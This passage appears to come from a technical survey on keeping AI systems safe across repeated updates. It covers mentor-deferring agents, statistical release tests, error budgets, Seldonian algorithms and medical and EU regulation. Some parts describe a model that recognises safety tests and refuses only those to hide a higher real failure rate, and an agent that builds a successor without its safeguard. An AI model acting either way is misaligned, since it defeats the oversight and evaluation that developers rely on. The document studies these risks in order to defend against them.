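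*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) adds a growth rate for regret, roughly T^(2/3) when measured against the best mentor. The agent receives rewards between 0 and 1 but believes that a reward of −L is possible. Once it is used to high rewards, it expects anything new to offer little gain and a risk of a huge loss. It hands control to a mentor whenever its predicted value falls to −1 or below, and also at random times that become rarer.

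The agent provably never causes an event for the first time if L is at least 2^(K+C), where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that recognises the event and C is a constant. For K = 100, L must be more than 10^30 even if C is zero. The agent treats good surprises like bad ones, so it may also avoid achievements that none of its mentors could have managed. No computer can run it exactly, because its beliefs cover every computable environment.

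The regret in this bound, like ordinary regret, takes the agent's past mistakes as given, so any guarantee against traps has to come from the separate safety theorem.

### When the assumptions about the world are wrong

All these Bayesian results assume that the true environment is among the hypotheses. Vanessa Kosoy has warned that a regret bound guarantees nothing when this assumption fails. In her own algorithm, for example, if the true environment is missing from the list and every listed hypothesis wrongly implies that an action is safe, the agent takes that action without asking.

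She expects the greatest danger at intermediate levels of ability, where an AI is powerful enough to do catastrophic damage but can't yet model people well enough to know that it shouldn't. She therefore proposes a second requirement, that running the AI should not make things worse than not running it. This must hold in every world that satisfies a few basic assumptions, even if the AI's model of that world is wrong.

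We can measure this by comparing two histories. In one, a safe baseline policy acts until a chosen future event S, and in the other the AI does. After S, the best available policy takes over in both. If the expected outcome is worth 100 after the baseline and 97 after the AI, the AI's "dangerousness" is 3. The switch matters because an AI could do well before S while destroying opportunities that a better system would need later.

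It is unclear whether an AI can meet this requirement. It could test its predictions of people's answers on a random sample of questions without assuming much about how people think. But as Kosoy acknowledges, the AI can't rule out that a person would change their answer after hearing a good objection.

Plaut and colleagues do not need the list of possible worlds, but their theorem's bound on mistakes still requires the mentor's policy to belong to the known class Π.

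### If the learner itself is updated

These theorems describe one algorithm that runs from the first round to the last. None of them covers retraining a deployed model, which replaces the learner partway through, so the argument here is informal analysis rather than a published result.

In the algorithm of Plaut and colleagues, learning changes only the weights on the policies and the list of stored examples. The distance measure and the rule for asking about distant inputs stay fixed. If developers instead train a language model to ask for help, the next training run can change which inputs it treats as unfamiliar and how readily it asks about them, because both depend on the model's weights.

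Step 2 of the 2025 proof shows that the total extra risk is at most Lε times the number of mistakes, whichever learner makes them. A company could therefore replace the learner as often as it liked, provided that the total number of mistakes stayed small and the distances and stored examples remained valid. For a million rounds in one dimension with L = 1, ε is 0.001, so 100 mistakes add a risk of at most 0.1. In ten dimensions, ε is 0.28, and four mistakes make the bound useless. Nobody has proved any such limit on mistakes for a fine-tuned neural network.

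If distances come from the model's own features, an update can also invalidate them. Suppose new training makes the model represent a question about 5 milligrams of a drug and a question about 5 grams the same way. The distance between them is then zero, although the safe answers differ. No value of L satisfies local generalisation, and the agent treats the second question as familiar because it has seen the first.

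An image classifier can get worse at recognising unfamiliar inputs even when its task performance does not decline. In *TOOD*, ElAraby, Nashed and Paull (2026) trained classifiers on five tasks in turn and tested them on images from none of the tasks. With one training method, accuracy on the first task stayed high, but the probability that the classifier scored an image from that task as more familiar than an unrelated one fell by 35 percentage points.

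That result used a familiarity score based on the classifier's outputs. The average score for first-task images fell from about 18 to 6, while unrelated images scored between 6 and 8. With a fixed threshold, such a system would ask too often, because familiar inputs would score below the threshold. If the developer lowered it to stop the unnecessary requests, unfamiliar inputs would pass it too. Recalibrating the scores with stored examples recovered most of the loss.

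Recalibration did not help with distances, which Plaut and colleagues' algorithm uses. The typical distance from an unrelated image to the nearest familiar one shrank by about 28% over the five tasks, because the new classes filled space that had been empty. In the mentor model, a shorter distance means the mentor has dealt with a similar case. Here, the unrelated images looked more familiar although the classifier had learned nothing about them.

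The evidence for language models is weaker. Sahoo and colleagues added artificial noise to text embeddings, and the accuracy of a classifier that detected toxic comments fell to chance while its confidence stayed high. They describe noise of size 0.02 as turning an embedding by about one degree, but their formula adds random noise to each of the embedding's 896 numbers separately, which turns it by about 31 degrees. They acknowledge that real updates may change embeddings differently.

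A model may recognise that a question is unfamiliar and still answer it, so readiness to ask is a separate problem. If training gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for both a wrong answer and "I don't know", guessing never earns less than saying "I don't know". *Abstain-R1* (2026) warns that reinforcement fine-tuning can encourage guessing in this way. *AbstentionBench* (2025) found that larger models were no better at declining unanswerable questions, and that more accurate models were not always better.

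Developers can train the behaviour back in, but the model may then decline answerable questions too. *DeclineCraft* (2026) tested a model with about three billion parameters before and after such training. The share of unanswerable questions it correctly declined rose from 35.7% to 89.3%, but afterwards it attempted only 43.6% of the answerable ones. The test was somewhat unfair to this model, which had learned to decline whenever the supplied documents lacked the answer, even if it could have answered correctly without them.

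The multiplication at the start of this section also applies to updates. If each update has a 1% chance of destroying the model's readiness to ask, twenty updates have an 18% chance of destroying it. At Cursor's pace of about 1,750 releases a year, keeping the yearly risk at 1% would require a risk of no more than about one in 175,000 per release.

Restarting the algorithm after each update would avoid relying on outdated distances, but the agent would lose its stored examples. If the algorithm restarts ten times in a million rounds and uses the recommended settings for each shorter run, the one-dimensional regret bound rises from 0.01 to 0.22, and requests rise from 100,000 to 147,000.

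A better design would keep the safeguard outside the model. The developer could store the original inputs with the mentor's answers, measure distance with a separate frozen network, and write the rule for when to ask the mentor into ordinary software. Updates would then change only the proposed action. A frozen detector can still become outdated as inputs change. In *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), a detector calibrated to raise false alarms on 10% of familiar inputs raised them on 19.4%. A detector that learns from its own unchecked decisions can collapse, so new examples should come from the mentor. If the company changes its rules, it also has to correct the old answers, because the theorem assumes the mentor's policy never changes.

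This design works only if the next version keeps the safeguard. Ebtekar and Cohen point out that their agent might build a successor without it, and that a mentor who took control of the original might be unable to stop the successor. They leave this problem to future work.

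## Testing every update against a fixed safety standard

A developer who cannot prove anything about how a model learns can still control which versions reach users. After each training run, the developer tests the new version and releases it only if the results show that it is safe enough. Otherwise, the old version stays in service. The guarantee applies to the released versions, so it doesn't require the training loss to be convex, and it still holds if earlier versions shaped the training data.

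Two kinds of error can still build up over many updates. If the developer allows each version to be one percentage point less safe than the last, safety can fall by twenty points over twenty updates even though every update passed. The chance of at least one wrong approval also grows as more unsafe versions are tested. If a test approves an unsafe version 5% of the time, and the developer runs independent tests on fifty unsafe versions, that chance is 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92%.

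### Gradual decline in medical software

A drug can win approval because it is not much worse than an existing one, and a later drug can then win approval by comparison with that drug. Drug researchers call the gradual decline that can result "bio-creep". In *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) studied the same problem in diagnostic software that its manufacturer keeps updating.

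They let the manufacturer propose any change, good or bad, and simulated automatic policies for approving it. Each version had a sensitivity (the share of sick patients it identifies) and a specificity (the share of healthy patients it clears). An update was acceptable if neither measure fell by more than 5 points and at least one rose. The policies were:

- Blind approves every update.
- Reset compares the update with the latest approved version, at a 5% error rate.
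- Baseline compares it with the original version, also at a 5% error rate.
- BAC (short for "bad approval count") compares it with every version approved so far, and limits the expected number of bad approvals to 0.2 in any window of 15 time steps.

The table shows the average sensitivity of the last approved version in two simulations.

| Policy | Proposals slowly get worse | Proposals improve, then fluctuate |
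|---|---|---|
| No updates | 78.8% | 69.7% |
| Blind | uninformative | 71.1% |
| Reset | 71.5% | 80.1% |
| Baseline | 77.9% | 74.9% |
| BAC | 77.8% | 79.9% |

In the first simulation, each proposed update lost 2.5 points on one measure and gained 1.25 on the other, and the measure that lost points alternated. Reset approved about nine of these updates and lost about seven points on both measures. In the second simulation, Baseline accepted almost any update that beat the original, so it approved over 40 and lost much of the earlier improvement. A fixed reference therefore protects the original standard but not later gains. To keep those gains, a developer also has to compare each update with the better versions, as BAC does.

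BAC is conservative, so it delays good updates. When every proposal improved both measures by 4 points, average sensitivity over the whole run was 75.3% with BAC, 77.1% with Reset and 79.0% with Blind.

The proof for BAC adds up the error rates of the separate tests, since the expected number of bad approvals cannot exceed their sum. BAC keeps this sum at or below 0.2 in each window, so over ten windows it allows up to two bad approvals on average. Feng and colleagues concluded that no such policy could control errors indefinitely without sacrificing much performance, and suggested that experts also review the software every couple of years.

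The proof also assumes that the patient population stays the same. In a simulation where the ranking of versions changed over time, BAC approved versions that only briefly looked better. Average sensitivity was 68.7%, compared with 71.2% when the model was never updated. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) confirms that such tests control errors only if the data come from one distribution over the entire period.

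### A reference model and an error budget

If the developer requires every version to score within one point of the same reference model, losses cannot add up from one update to the next. The twentieth version will still be within one point of the reference, unless a test result is wrong. An absolute limit, such as an attack success rate below 1%, has the same effect.

A developer can limit the chance of ever approving an unsafe version by dividing one error budget among all future updates. *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (Sun, Zeng and Wang, 2026) gives update number r a share of 6/(π²r²), and these shares add up to 1 even if the updates never end. With a total budget of 5%, the first update gets an error rate of 3.0%, the tenth 0.03% and the fiftieth 0.0012%. The 5% limit holds however the developer chooses the updates.

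Sun and colleagues tested this on AI agents that analyse data. In one example, the agent decided whether a drug was equivalent to a reference product, and wrongly declaring equivalence counted as a failure. Claude Sonnet 5.5 proposed ten updates to the agent in each of 20 runs. The validator froze each new version, generated fresh datasets for which "equivalent" was the wrong answer, and approved the version only if its failure rate was provably below 4.5% in every scenario.

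When Sun and colleagues approved every update that improved the agent's ability to detect true equivalence, every run released a version with a failure rate above the 5% limit, and the worst reached 9.8%. Reusing one fixed set of test cases let such versions through in a fifth of the runs. The full procedure let none through in any run, and it kept 82% of the detection ability that perfect knowledge of each version would have allowed. In a second example, where the agent decided whether to launch product features, approving updates for improvement alone led to a version that launched useless features up to 81.7% of the time.

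### How many tests a limit needs

Suppose a model gets n independent harmful requests and refuses them all. If its true failure rate were p, the chance of this would be (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance is 5% when p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3. So after n tests without a failure, the developer can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3/n, a result known as the rule of three.

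The next table gives the exact numbers and shows how they rise when all updates share a 5% error budget.

| Limit on failure rate | One update on its own | First update in the budget | Fiftieth update in the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 69 | 221 |
| 1% | 299 | 348 | 1,127 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 3,492 | 11,312 |
| One in a million | 3.0 million | 3.5 million | 11.3 million |

Staying within the budget takes few extra tests, because the number needed per update grows only with the logarithm of the number of updates. At Cursor's pace, the last of a year's 1,750 releases would need 1,834 failure-free tests for a 1% limit. This partly explains why Sun and colleagues are more optimistic than Feng and colleagues. The validator in Sun and colleagues' work can simulate as many cases as necessary, whereas a medical manufacturer has to wait for patients.

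A model must be much safer than the limit to be likely to pass without any failures. A model with a true failure rate of 0.5% passes 299 tests 22% of the time. Even at 0.1%, it passes 299 tests 74% of the time and 1,127 tests 32% of the time. If the developer allows one failure, a 1% limit requires 473 tests instead of 299.

### Stopping a test early

These numbers hold only if the developer fixes the number of tests in advance. A developer who keeps checking the results and stops as soon as they look good gives an update many chances to pass by luck. Usama and Qadir (2026), in *Where Did the Update Go?*, simulated updates whose true rate was exactly at a 2% limit. When they recalculated a standard 95% bound after every five samples, 33% of these updates passed at some point, instead of the intended 5%.

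An anytime-valid test stays correct whenever the developer stops. Zhou, Xie and Liu (2026), in *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates*, explain such tests as betting. The developer starts with a wealth of 1 and bets that the model is safer than the limit. For a 2% limit, one possible bet, of a kind that Usama and Qadir use, multiplies the wealth by 0.995/0.98, or about 1.015, after each safe answer and by 0.25 after each failure. If the true failure rate is 2%, the average multiplier is

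0.98 × (0.995/0.98) + 0.02 × 0.25 = 1,

so the game is fair. At higher failure rates the developer loses money on average. In a fair or losing game, the chance of ever multiplying the starting wealth by 20 is at most 1 in 20. The developer can therefore approve the model as soon as the wealth reaches 20, with an error rate of at most 5%. This takes 198 safe answers if there are no failures, and each failure adds about 91 more.

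Usama and Qadir reduce the 198 to 172 by mixing several bets, compared with 149 for a test of fixed size. If the developer has not chosen a limit in advance, their method needs 451. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) extends the idea to auditors who choose each test based on earlier results, as people do when looking for a model's weak points.

*Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) combines anytime-valid tests with a shrinking error budget to check the edits agents make to their own instructions and settings. Its procedure rejects an edit whenever the evidence is unclear, so it may permanently stop approving edits.

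### Algorithms that can refuse to return a model

Developers can also build the test into the training algorithm. Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (2019), call an algorithm Seldonian, after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*, if

probability that g(trained model) ≤ 0 is at least 1 − δ.

The user chooses δ and the function g, which is positive when the model behaves unacceptably. For example, g could be the attack success rate minus 1%.

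The algorithm trains a candidate model on one part of its data and uses the rest to calculate an upper confidence bound on g. If the bound is zero or less, it returns the candidate. If not, it returns "no solution found", and the user keeps the old model.

Thomas and colleagues used this method to adjust insulin doses in a simulation of type 1 diabetes, where any increase in low blood sugar counted as unacceptable. A standard algorithm often caused such an increase, even though its reward penalised low blood sugar. The Seldonian algorithm caused no such increase in 200 trials, and it found better treatments with one to five months of data.

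In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025) applied the method to three language models with up to about three billion parameters. They trained a cost model to score how harmful each answer is, fine-tuned each language model to be helpful under a deliberately strict limit on that score, and then ran the safety test on held-out prompts.

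The guarantee therefore limits the average score from the cost model, which is only a proxy for harm. The cost model is trained on people's judgements of which of two answers is more harmful. Adding 5 to every score would not change how well the model fits those judgements, so someone still has to work out how much real harm a given limit allows.

A Seldonian guarantee covers a single run of the algorithm. If every run uses δ = 5%, wrong approvals still accumulate over many runs. To limit them, the δs for all runs must add up to no more than a fixed total. Thomas and colleagues also exclude undesirable behaviour that the user never considered. GPT-4o's sycophancy, which no release test measured, is an example. In an earlier version of the paper, *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017), they wrote that it is generally impossible to guarantee that undesirable behaviour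 will never occur.

### When users' requests differ from the tests

A test result applies only to requests like those in the test. Suppose a model answers 0.5% of harmful requests in English and 4% of those in other languages. On a test set that is 90% English, it answers 0.85% overall and meets a 1% limit. If half of users' harmful requests are in other languages, it answers 2.25% of them overall.

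*A Survey on Preserving Fairness Guarantees in Changing Environments* (2022) describes a Seldonian method by Giguere and colleagues for this situation. The developer states the share of users, or a range of shares, that will belong to each group, and the safety test calculates its bound for those shares. In the example, if other languages could make up as much as 20% of harmful requests, the rate could reach 1.2%, so the algorithm would return no model.

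A developer who cannot name the relevant groups can use a cruder bound. If no kind of request is more than three times as common in deployment as in testing, the failure rate in deployment is at most three times the rate in testing. This bound does not apply when deployment includes a new type of attack that the test set does not contain.

Separate limits for each group are more robust than one overall limit because, in the example, a changing mix of languages alters the overall rate but not the rate within each language. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) proves a similar result for fairness. When only the share of positive cases within each group changes, a classifier's error rates for positive and negative cases stay the same, but the overall share of people it accepts can change.

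### What regulators require

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets makers of medical devices submit a plan for future changes. Its current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends that the plan contain the intended changes, the methods for developing, validating and implementing them, and an assessment of their impact. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device, and the manufacturer can then make the planned changes without a new application for each one. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) reports that the guidance also explains which changes still need a new submission.

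So far, few companies use this option. A study by Patryk Dabek and colleagues, reported by RAPS, a professional society for regulatory affairs, found that most makers of AI-enabled devices had no such plan.

The EU's AI Act takes a similar approach to high-risk AI systems, which must pass a conformity assessment before they go on the market. The Act's current text, in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), defines a "substantial modification" as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. Under Article 43(4) of the text adopted in 2024, such a change requires a new assessment. If a system keeps learning after release, changes that the provider determined and documented in advance do not count as substantial modifications. Article 15(4) of the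 2024 text also requires providers of such systems to reduce the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, a danger in reactive tasks.

These rules do not apply yet. An amending regulation entered into force in July 2026. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), it moved the start date for many high-risk systems, such as those for hiring or credit assessment, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. According to the National Law Review, the date for AI inside products such as medical devices is 2 August 2028, and the separate rules for general-purpose models keep their original timetable.

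Systems on the market before these dates can stay there under the old rules unless their design changes. A significant design change after the deadline makes the full set of obligations apply, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. A provider could therefore have a reason to delay an update, even one that would make the system safer.

### Whether updates stay within their declared scope

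Both sets of rules favour changes that developers declare in advance, which makes sense only if an update changes what it is meant to and little else. Usama and Qadir tested whether updates do this by declaring each update's subject before training, then counting the answers that changed on other subjects.

Usama and Qadir fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 medical questions. The update changed 22.1% of the model's answers to medical questions, but it also changed 9.9% of its answers on other subjects. Accuracy on those subjects rose by 1.1 points, so an accuracy test would not have revealed these changes. When they penalised changes in the model's answers to a sample of non-medical questions, the share of changed answers on other subjects fell from 9.9% to 1.4%, and most of the medical improvement remained.

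They also trained two models on four updates in a row and compared each final model with the original, counting only answers outside all four declared subjects.

| Result after four updates | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Changed answers, ordinary fine-tuning | 19.0% | 41.1% |
| Changed answers, with the penalty | 4.3% | 5.8% |
| Upper bound with the penalty, adding up four separate tests | 12.0% | 17.6% |
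| Upper bound with the penalty, testing against the original | 5.2% | 6.8% |

Testing the updated model directly against the original gives a much tighter bound than adding up the bounds for separate updates, because each separate bound includes its own allowance for sampling error. But even when the overall rate of unintended changes is low, the damage can be concentrated in one area. In another experiment, an update meant to change certain facts altered only 5.3% of Qwen's answers outside the intended scope, but about 90% of the answers in one group of neighbouring facts.

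This approach does not work for open conversation. Usama and Qadir reran the unchanged models with a different number of requests processed together, and 21% of Qwen's chat responses and 11% of Llama's changed in substance. No update could therefore pass even a 10% limit on changed responses. A limit on harmful responses avoids this problem, since two different responses can both be safe.

### Reused tests, recognised tests and rare failures

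New test cases cost money, so developers are tempted to reuse old ones. According to *PACE* (2026), self-improving agents almost always keep a change if it scores higher on a small, fixed test set, which amounts to running many significance tests without correcting for their number. Sun and colleagues describe the extreme case, a version that answers every stored test case correctly and everything else incorrectly.

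Reusing test cases is safer if the developer learns only whether each version passed. *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (2022) builds on this idea. After 49 pass-or-fail results, there are at most 2^49 possible histories, and so at most that many possible fiftieth versions. Dividing the fiftieth update's error rate by 2^49 raises the number of failure-free tests needed for a 1% failure limit from 1,127 to about 4,500. The same 4,500 test cases could then be used for all fifty updates, instead of about 47,000 new ones. However, a model that fails once in a thousand requests would pass all 4,500 tests only about 1% of the time, and a single leak of the test cases into the training data would invalidate the guarantee.

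Testing an update also requires judging the model's answers correctly. Zhou and colleagues combine a cheap AI judge with a smaller set of human labels, and send people more of the cases where the true result could be much worse than the judge predicts. They warn that a judge that shares the training signal's biases can overstate an update's benefits.

More tests do not help if the model can recognise them. Sun and colleagues explicitly assume that a version cannot tell simulated cases from real ones. Suppose a model would answer 10% of harmful requests from real users, but recognises nine tests out of ten and refuses those. It then fails only 1% of the tests. Even a million such tests would only make the developer more confident that the failure rate is 1%, when for real users it is 10%.

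For the rarest and most severe failures, the number of tests is prohibitive even if the model behaves the same way in tests and in use. A limit of one failure in a million requires three million tests without a failure. ChatGPT gave more than 350 million answers during the five days of the sycophantic update, so even that limit would have allowed more than 350 failures. The earlier example, with a 1% total risk of catastrophe over a million rounds, required a limit of one in 100 million, which takes 300 million tests. A company that releases a new version every five hours would have to run about 17,000 tests per second.
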